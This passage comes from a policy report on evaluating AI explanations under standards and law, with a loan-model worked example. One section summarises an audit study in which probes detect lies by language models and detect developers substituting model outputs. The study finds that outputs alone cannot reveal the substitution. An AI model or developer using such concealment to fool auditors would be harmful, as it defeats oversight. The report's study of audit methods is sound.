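In Europe, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. It missed its original deadline of April 2025. The planned part on logging, transparency and human oversight is the natural place for rules on explanations.

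### How one lesson reached a standard

Nearly all of the practitioner studies report that an explanation can look right and be false. The ISO/IEC specification partly reflects this finding. It has one clause on evaluating a system's explanation component and another on how explanations help evaluate the system. ISO/IEC's draft of March 2025 states that explainability should help ensure "that a decision was taken for the right reasons". An annex on limitations covers confirmation bias and excessive persuasion, but annexes of this kind don't set requirements.

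The draft also distinguishes a "rationale" from a "justification". A rationale is the information the system based its decision on. A justification is information that would be sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. This distinction is close to the one between an explanation with fidelity and one that is only plausible. Practitioners who compare explanations with expert opinion could use the two terms to see what that comparison misses.

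But the draft defines an explanation as either of them, expressed in a way people can understand. A supplier could therefore give the truck analyst a sensible argument about cabs and cargo beds, and it would count as an explanation even if the model had relied on the dirt road.

Some researchers want explanations of this kind. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a four-day seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One speaker, Peter Clark, described an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. Such an argument can help someone check an answer, but it doesn't help a tester who needs to know what the model relied on.

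The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy", which is how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. The result depends on the choice of test cases. The cargo-bed argument would do well as long as every military truck in the test stood on a dirt road. It would fail once the test included civilian trucks on dirt roads, because people would expect "civilian" from the explanation and the model would output "military".

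The 2021 report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes more clearly between whether an explanation is accurate and whether its audience understands it. An explanation is accurate if it correctly reflects how the system reached its output. The report treats these as separate principles and sets no pass mark for either.

The ISO/IEC wording can't be traced to particular practitioners. The introduction describes inconsistent terminology as a problem, as Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees did, but gives no source for the complaint. The foreword names the subcommittee that wrote the document but doesn't identify the experience any clause is based on.

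### A clearer path, for a different kind of test

The history of the measurement network's document is better recorded. In December 2025, NIST's AI centre hosted network members and people from industry in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. According to NIST (2026), participants reached a preliminary consensus that reflected much of the centre's own work, including its draft on benchmark tests. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the resulting document as the network's first best-practice guidance. Several of the institutes that wrote it test models themselves, so they could draw on their own practical experience.

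NAAIMES advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which closely resembles the professor's habit in Hossain and colleagues' interviews. Industry participants in those interviews said they could rarely afford human ratings, so many companies apparently skip this step.

The advice makes sense for the tests the document covers, which mostly measure what a model can do. Someone who knows the subject can judge whether an answer to a science question is correct, but can judge only how plausible an explanation is. If a committee copied the advice into a standard for explanations without adding a fidelity test, it would make a plausibility check official practice.

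The document also leaves out studies of whether AI helps people do a task, and refers evaluators to separate guidance on them. The bank would need such a study for its loan officers. In early 2026, UK AISI still called it an open question how to test whole systems rather than models. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that such tests must fit the setting, the purpose and the audience. The network plans to focus on AI agents next.

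### Fixed metrics or a test for each use

Many practitioners would like a committee to specify how to test explanations. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees asked for standard benchmarks and for data sets in which people have marked the right explanation, though scoring explanations against such data sets again risks rewarding plausibility. Fixed metrics would let buyers compare suppliers and stop suppliers from running several measures and reporting only the most flattering one. They would also make it easier to repeat studies, which another Dagstuhl speaker said researchers in this field rarely do.

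Choosing the metrics is difficult. A review presented at Dagstuhl found nearly 250 proposed properties of a good explanation in 160 publications. The properties that matter depend on what the explanation is for. When the goal is to improve a model, Stumpf and colleagues suggest comparing how much people improve it with and without the explanation, and giving less weight to user satisfaction. For an audit, they prioritize fidelity, stability, the auditor's understanding and how many cases the explanations cover.

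They also list the auditor's self-reported trust in the system, which is a strange choice because an explanation that succeeds in revealing a serious fault should lower that trust.

Moshkovitz and colleagues object to general metrics more strongly. They argue that many are mathematically precise but have no proven connection to what people do with explanations. They want researchers to treat the usefulness of a property such as stability as a hypothesis to test. If stability matters for debugging, people who get more stable explanations should find more faults. They would accept an automated score in place of studies with people only after such a study has confirmed the hypothesis, and only for that task.

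NAAIMES makes a related point about automated grading, which can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. It also separates how outputs are scored from how they are produced, which this debate tends to mix up. Evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but they may vary the prompts and settings to see a model at its best. A standard for explanations could similarly fix the fidelity test for each type of explanation and let suppliers choose the method that does best on it.

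Usefulness is harder to standardise because it depends on the people and the task. Suppose two suppliers each offer the bank a chart for its loan model. In a standard test with 20 planted faults, the first chart exposes 18 and the second 14. In a trial with loan officers, where the bank's pass mark is a 5 percent reduction in the cost of wrong decisions, the first chart achieves 2 percent and the second 6 percent. Developers looking for faults should therefore use the first chart, and loan officers should use the second. If a standard combined the results into a single score, one of the two groups would get the wrong chart.

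A committee can standardise the design of a trial that tests whether explanations are useful. The Dagstuhl participants worked towards this with reusable experiments, and sketched examples for classifying tumours, hiring staff and deciding which patients need intensive care. They also recommend checking that an explanation is technically sound before showing it to users. The Food and Drug Administration researchers' framework uses the reverse order, with plausibility before fidelity. A standard trial could require a comparison group that sees the model's output without the explanation, a minimum number of cases where the model is wrong, and a pass mark set in advance. The bank would still have to supply the officers, the loans and the 5 percent figure.

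## What evidence a policymaker should ask for

An official who must accept or reject an explanation will mostly see the kinds of evidence researchers usually produce. *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, a February 2025 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reviewed that evidence in research papers on recommendation systems, which suggest things like films or products. Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner recorded how each paper supported its claim that a system was explainable or interpretable.

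Researchers have evaluated AI explanations in at least five ways. In a case study, they discuss a few example explanations. In a comparative evaluation, they measure their system against others. In parameter tuning, they change the system's settings to see how the results change. Surveys ask people what they think of the explanations, and operational evaluations test the system in conditions close to real use.

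Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*, reports that case studies appeared in 88 percent of the papers and comparisons in 63 percent, but surveys in only 19 percent and operational evaluations in 4 percent. Many papers combined several approaches. CSET concludes that researchers strongly favour testing whether they built a system to their own specification (correctness) over testing whether it works as intended in the real world (effectiveness).

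Correctness in this sense is weaker than fidelity. If the specification requires three bars that add up to the risk score, a system that draws three such bars is correct even if they don't reflect how it computed the score. The figure for surveys also overstates how often researchers test usefulness, since people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

The review covers only recommendation systems, and CSET warns that the pattern may not hold elsewhere. A false explanation of a film suggestion does little harm, so researchers have less reason to test it than an explanation of a tumour diagnosis. Even so, *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) found 124 papers that report user studies of explanations for recommendations. But Suh and colleagues searched across all of explainable AI and found tests with people in under 1 percent of papers, so the shortage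 probably extends beyond recommendation systems.

CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"* advises policymakers to invest in evaluation standards and in people who can judge whether an evaluation suits its setting. The papers CSET reviewed used "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently, so a rule that requires either should define it.

### Five tiers of evidence

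*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes a five-tier scale, TRUST, for grading the evidence behind an explanation method. Each tier requires stronger independent evidence than the one below.

Iterative random forest (iRF) is a method biologists use to find inputs that act together. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. iRF trains several forests in sequence, each new one giving more weight to the inputs the previous one relied on most. If two inputs appear on the same path through a tree, iRF treats them as a possible interaction. It then repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data and keeps only the interactions that appear repeatedly.

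| Tier | What it demands | Grade for iRF | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model predicts well, and the explanation is faithful to it and relevant to a stated user and task | Robust | Predictions at least matched those of ordinary forests, and the interactions come directly from the trees |
| 2. Epistemic grounding | Independent experts check the explanations, with safeguards against wishful reading and a workload they can manage | Partial | Heart specialists reviewed findings without knowing which were real, but long lists still strain reviewers |
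| 3. Shared understanding | Similar inputs get similar explanations, and everyone concerned reads them the same way | Robust | iRF keeps only stable findings and states them in biologists' own terms |
| 4. Transferability | The method works on dozens of data sets, and in cases where the right answer is known | Partial | Three biological problems, plus simulations |
| 5. Prospective validation | Somebody acts on the explanation and the result confirms it | Robust | Laboratory experiments confirmed 4 of 5 predicted gene effects in a heart disease |

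The grade for the top tier is generous. With 4 successes out of 5, the true success rate could be from about 28 to 99 percent. Sanchez and Yu also count a fruit-fly study in which 80 percent of 20 predicted interactions matched experiments. Those experiments had already been published, so they were not prospective tests. The same comparison is also used to support the Tier 2 grade. Yu helped develop iRF and the other three methods in the paper, so someone else should repeat the grading.

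The other methods got lower grades. CD-T, for example, is "partial" on four tiers and has no evidence for the fifth. It identifies which words and which parts of a language model drive the model's reading of prostate cancer reports. Urologists found the highlighted words relevant to the diagnosis. But the highlights show which words influenced the model, and nobody has clearly shown that clinicians can translate them into a diagnostic reason.

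The Tier 2 safeguard would be worth copying when the bank's risk analysts review its charts before launch. The bank could mix in charts that belong to other applicants and ask the analysts to pick them out. If they can't, their approval of the real charts means very little.

### Does the top tier ask too much?

Biologists use explanations to discover something about genes, so an experiment on genes is the right test. The bank's chart is only meant to describe a model. To pass Tier 5 the way biologists do, the bank would have to act on the chart, perhaps by helping a random half of applicants pay down debt and waiting to see whether fewer of them default. This would take years, and it would test the wrong claim, because the model may rely on debt even if paying it off makes no difference to defaults.

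Sanchez and Yu define success in relation to the system's purpose, so a live trial with loan officers might count as evidence. But they also write that methods satisfying all five tiers establish the "necessary foundation" for using AI systems safely. If a regulator required robust evidence on every tier for approval, none of their four methods would pass, including iRF.

A better rule is to match the tier to the claim. If the bank tells applicants that paying off a debt will make them safer borrowers, or a hospital changes a treatment because of an explanation, the claim is about the world, and a policymaker can fairly ask for the full Tier 5 test. If the explanation only describes a model, Tiers 1 to 3 are enough for routine use, together with one small part of Tier 5, a prediction written down in advance. For example, if the chart shows that postcode contributes nothing outside the high-risk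 areas, the bank can predict that swapping one ordinary postcode for another in next month's applications will change no score by more than a point. Making the swaps takes an afternoon and could show that the chart is wrong.

Tier 4 is mainly a job for a method's developers. A buyer learns more from one good test on its own model than from thirty tests on other people's models.

### What the law requires and leaves undefined

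In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) interpret EU and US policy as making explainability a central requirement for AI systems. The rules are much less specific about how to prove that an explanation works.

The EU's AI Act classes scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires suppliers to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

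Both articles were due to apply to credit scoring in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as many medical devices.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but not medical devices as such. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its start date is less certain because it is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk duties and yet depends on that chapter's definition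 of high-risk systems.

A European lender shouldn't wait for lawyers to settle this, because other EU law gives borrowers similar rights. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled on data protection law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a case about someone who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The company had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a merely plausible story about the decision would not be enough. Sending the customer a complex formula would not be enough either, but telling them how different data would have changed the result might be.

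American lenders have had a comparable duty for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. According to its official commentary, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The commentary allows lenders to choose the reasons in several ways, such as comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. As with the bank's choice of reference applicant, the comparison can determine whether debt is listed as a reason, so two letters giving different reasons for the same refusal could both follow the commentary.

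In medicine, an explanation can affect whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't need to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The Act contains no test for whether clinicians can actually review the basis. In joint principles published in 2024, the American, Canadian and British device regulators asked manufacturers to communicate a device's logic "when available", which gives manufacturers wide discretion.

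| Duty | What the text leaves open | Evidence an official could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | How transparent is transparent enough | Fidelity results for the delivered version, the method and reference used, known failures, and a check that ordinary officers read the chart correctly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | How often people must catch a wrong output | A trial with the organisation's own staff that includes wrong outputs and counts how many they overrule |
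| AI Act, Article 86, and the Consumer Credit Directive | How detailed the explanation must be | A counterfactual that the lender has run through the model in use, and a test of whether volunteers can spot an error planted in a practice file |
| Regulation B | Which comparison determines the reasons | The comparison group, and reruns showing that the stated reasons change the score |
| Cures Act exemption | How to show that clinicians can review the basis | A trial in which some recommendations are wrong |

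No court or regulator has confirmed that this evidence would be sufficient, but it would at least address the purpose of each duty, which a chart alone doesn't. Article 14 is the clearest case because it names overreliance as a danger. In the hospital trial with biased models, heatmaps did little to stop clinicians from following wrong predictions, so a supplier can't meet the article's aim just by supplying heatmaps.

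American agencies can ask for such evidence without a new AI law. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US public law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement gives them the mandate and authority to evaluate AI systems continually.

### Who produces the evidence

Developers can test most cheaply because they have the model, the data and the people who built it, but they also choose what to report. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), a former US official recalls that the government's small evaluation team lacked the funding and access to work inside the leading laboratories. The writer now runs an AI company, but the complaint fits the staff shortages that GAO found in weapons testing.

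Outside auditors usually have to negotiate for access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access matters. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied its access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's outputs alone to all its internal layers. Data was the number of queries or, in the test on language models, the number of recorded conversations. Compute was the size of the probe.

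They tried this on three tasks. In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. In the manipulation task, it had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the lie task, it predicted whether replies from four language models were lies. The fairness figures in the table are reductions in the error of the estimated gap. The others are gains on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

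| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulation | About 0.19 in all | Helps up to about 100 queries | Rarely helps |
| Lies | 0.13 for one internal layer, then 0.01 or less for each further layer | 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with the most data |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose the bank's auditor compares approval rates for men and women, and both are near 60 percent. With 50 applications from each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 19 percentage points. With 5,000 from each, it is about 2 points. Access to the model's weights would do little to narrow that margin.

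Outputs alone did not reveal manipulation. The probe's score stayed at 0.5 however many queries it made, because a yes or no answer doesn't show which application produced it. An auditor who suspects a supplier of substituting answers therefore needs to see inside the model or run the delivered copy on the bank's own machines.

In the lie task, access to a model's internal layers and data could partly replace each other. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. But even with the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, and for some of those kinds more access made the result worse.

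These numbers can't be copied into a regulation, because the fairness and manipulation tasks used small artificial models with five inputs, and no task involved checking an explanation. The general advice from Goyal and colleagues, to specify access, data and compute together for each audit objective, still applies. For example, a deletion test on the loan model only requires running it many times, while scrambling the weights requires permission to change them, and planting a shortcut requires the training code. An official who demands "full access" for every audit will meet resistance from suppliers and, in many cases, gain little extra evidence.

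Access also carries risks. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* lists legal liability for researchers, loss of trade secrets and exposure of personal data. For example, an audit of a lending model may need applicants' files.

### Independence, and what access is worth

After the incidents of summer 2026, leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Apollo wants these evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this because it is preparing to do such work.

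On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

The terms of an inquiry can limit it as much as the investigators' access does. Goyal and colleagues note that the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

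Auditors also need to be free to report bad news. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for AI companies not to own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also calls for several organisations to evaluate each company and to say where they disagree.

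Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds loopholes in the forum's more detailed rules. Their employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Even under these rules, an evaluator may still fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. A regulator could reduce that fear by choosing the auditor and paying it from a fee on all lenders, so that the company under audit has no say in whether the auditor is hired again.

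Even an independent auditor with full access may produce nothing useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point. Access allows testing, but it yields evidence only when somebody runs a test that the explanation could have failed and reports the result. Some tests can't succeed without access, as the manipulation task shows.

An official can ask what exactly a developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match, as *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) draws similar questions from biology, where students learn to ask them of every paper. If a supplier claims that officers understand the model, but the test was a survey in which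 officers called the chart clear, the evidence supports only the claim that officers found the chart clear.

### Questions for an official

Suppose two lenders use loan models with the same three inputs. At both lenders, loan officers see a chart beside the risk score that shows how much each input contributed to it. Each lender sends a banking supervisor its evidence for the chart, and the supervisor asks both the same nine questions.

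| Question | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who uses the explanation, and for what decision? | Loan officers, when they accept or overrule a score | "All stakeholders" |
| 2. What exactly does the lender claim? | Officers decide correctly more often with the chart | The model is transparent and trustworthy |
| 3. Which model, method and reference? | Version 4.2, exact Shapley values, one named reference applicant | "SHAP"; tested on version 3, while version 5 is in use |
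| 4. What result would have been a failure? | Set before the trial: a gain under 4 points, or a confidence interval that includes zero | None stated |
| 5. Is the explanation true of the model? | Auditor ran all eight mixtures for 500 applicants and got the same contributions | Contributions add up to the difference in score for every applicant |
| 6. Does it reveal a planted fault? | Yes, in 9 of 10 altered copies of the model | Not tested |
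| 7. Do people decide better, including when the score is wrong? | 60 loan officers: 70 percent correct without the chart, 76 with it | 30 head-office staff: 80 percent correct without it, 92 with it, on cases where the score was right |
| 8. Who tested it, and on what terms? | University team on a fixed fee, able to run the model and publish everything | Consultancy that also sells B software, full access to the weights for three weeks, summary only |
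| 9. What triggers a new test? | Any retraining, or an alarm on average contributions | The annual review |

Most of these questions need only careful reading. For questions 5 to 7, the supervisor needs somebody who can check the statistics.

The supervisor should accept A's submission. Each officer judged 25 past loans with the score alone and 25 with the chart as well, for a total of 1,500 decisions in each condition. The chart raised the number of correct decisions from 1,050 to 1,143, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 9 percentage points. In each condition, the model's recommendation was wrong for 600 of the 1,500 decisions. With the chart, officers followed fewer of the wrong recommendations (312, down from 360) and more of the 900 right ones (855, up from 810), so they got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones instead of just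 deferring more.

A's trial deliberately included many wrong scores. If the model is wrong on 20 percent of real applications and the officers respond to scores as they did in the trial, their accuracy would rise from 80 percent to about 86 percent. They would still follow roughly half of the wrong scores, so the lender can't present the chart as a safeguard against a bad model. The acceptance should cover only version 4.2 and loan officers. A has offered no evidence about the letters it sends to refused applicants and needs to test those separately.

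The policymaker should send B's submission back, although its accuracy figures are higher and its auditor had more access. The model's score was correct in every trial case, so someone who accepted every score without looking at the chart would have been right every time. Accuracy may have risen from 80 to 92 percent only because people deferred to the model. The contributions shown in the chart can also add up to the score and still be wrong. The consultancy could have tested them by scrambling the model's weights or planting a fault, but its summary mentions neither test. Its other business with B is a further reason to ask for the full report.

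B's chart may still be accurate, but the supervisor should ask B for a fidelity check on version 5 and a trial in which B's own loan officers are given some wrong scores. For 500 applicants, the check takes 4,000 runs of the model, which B could finish before replying to the letter.
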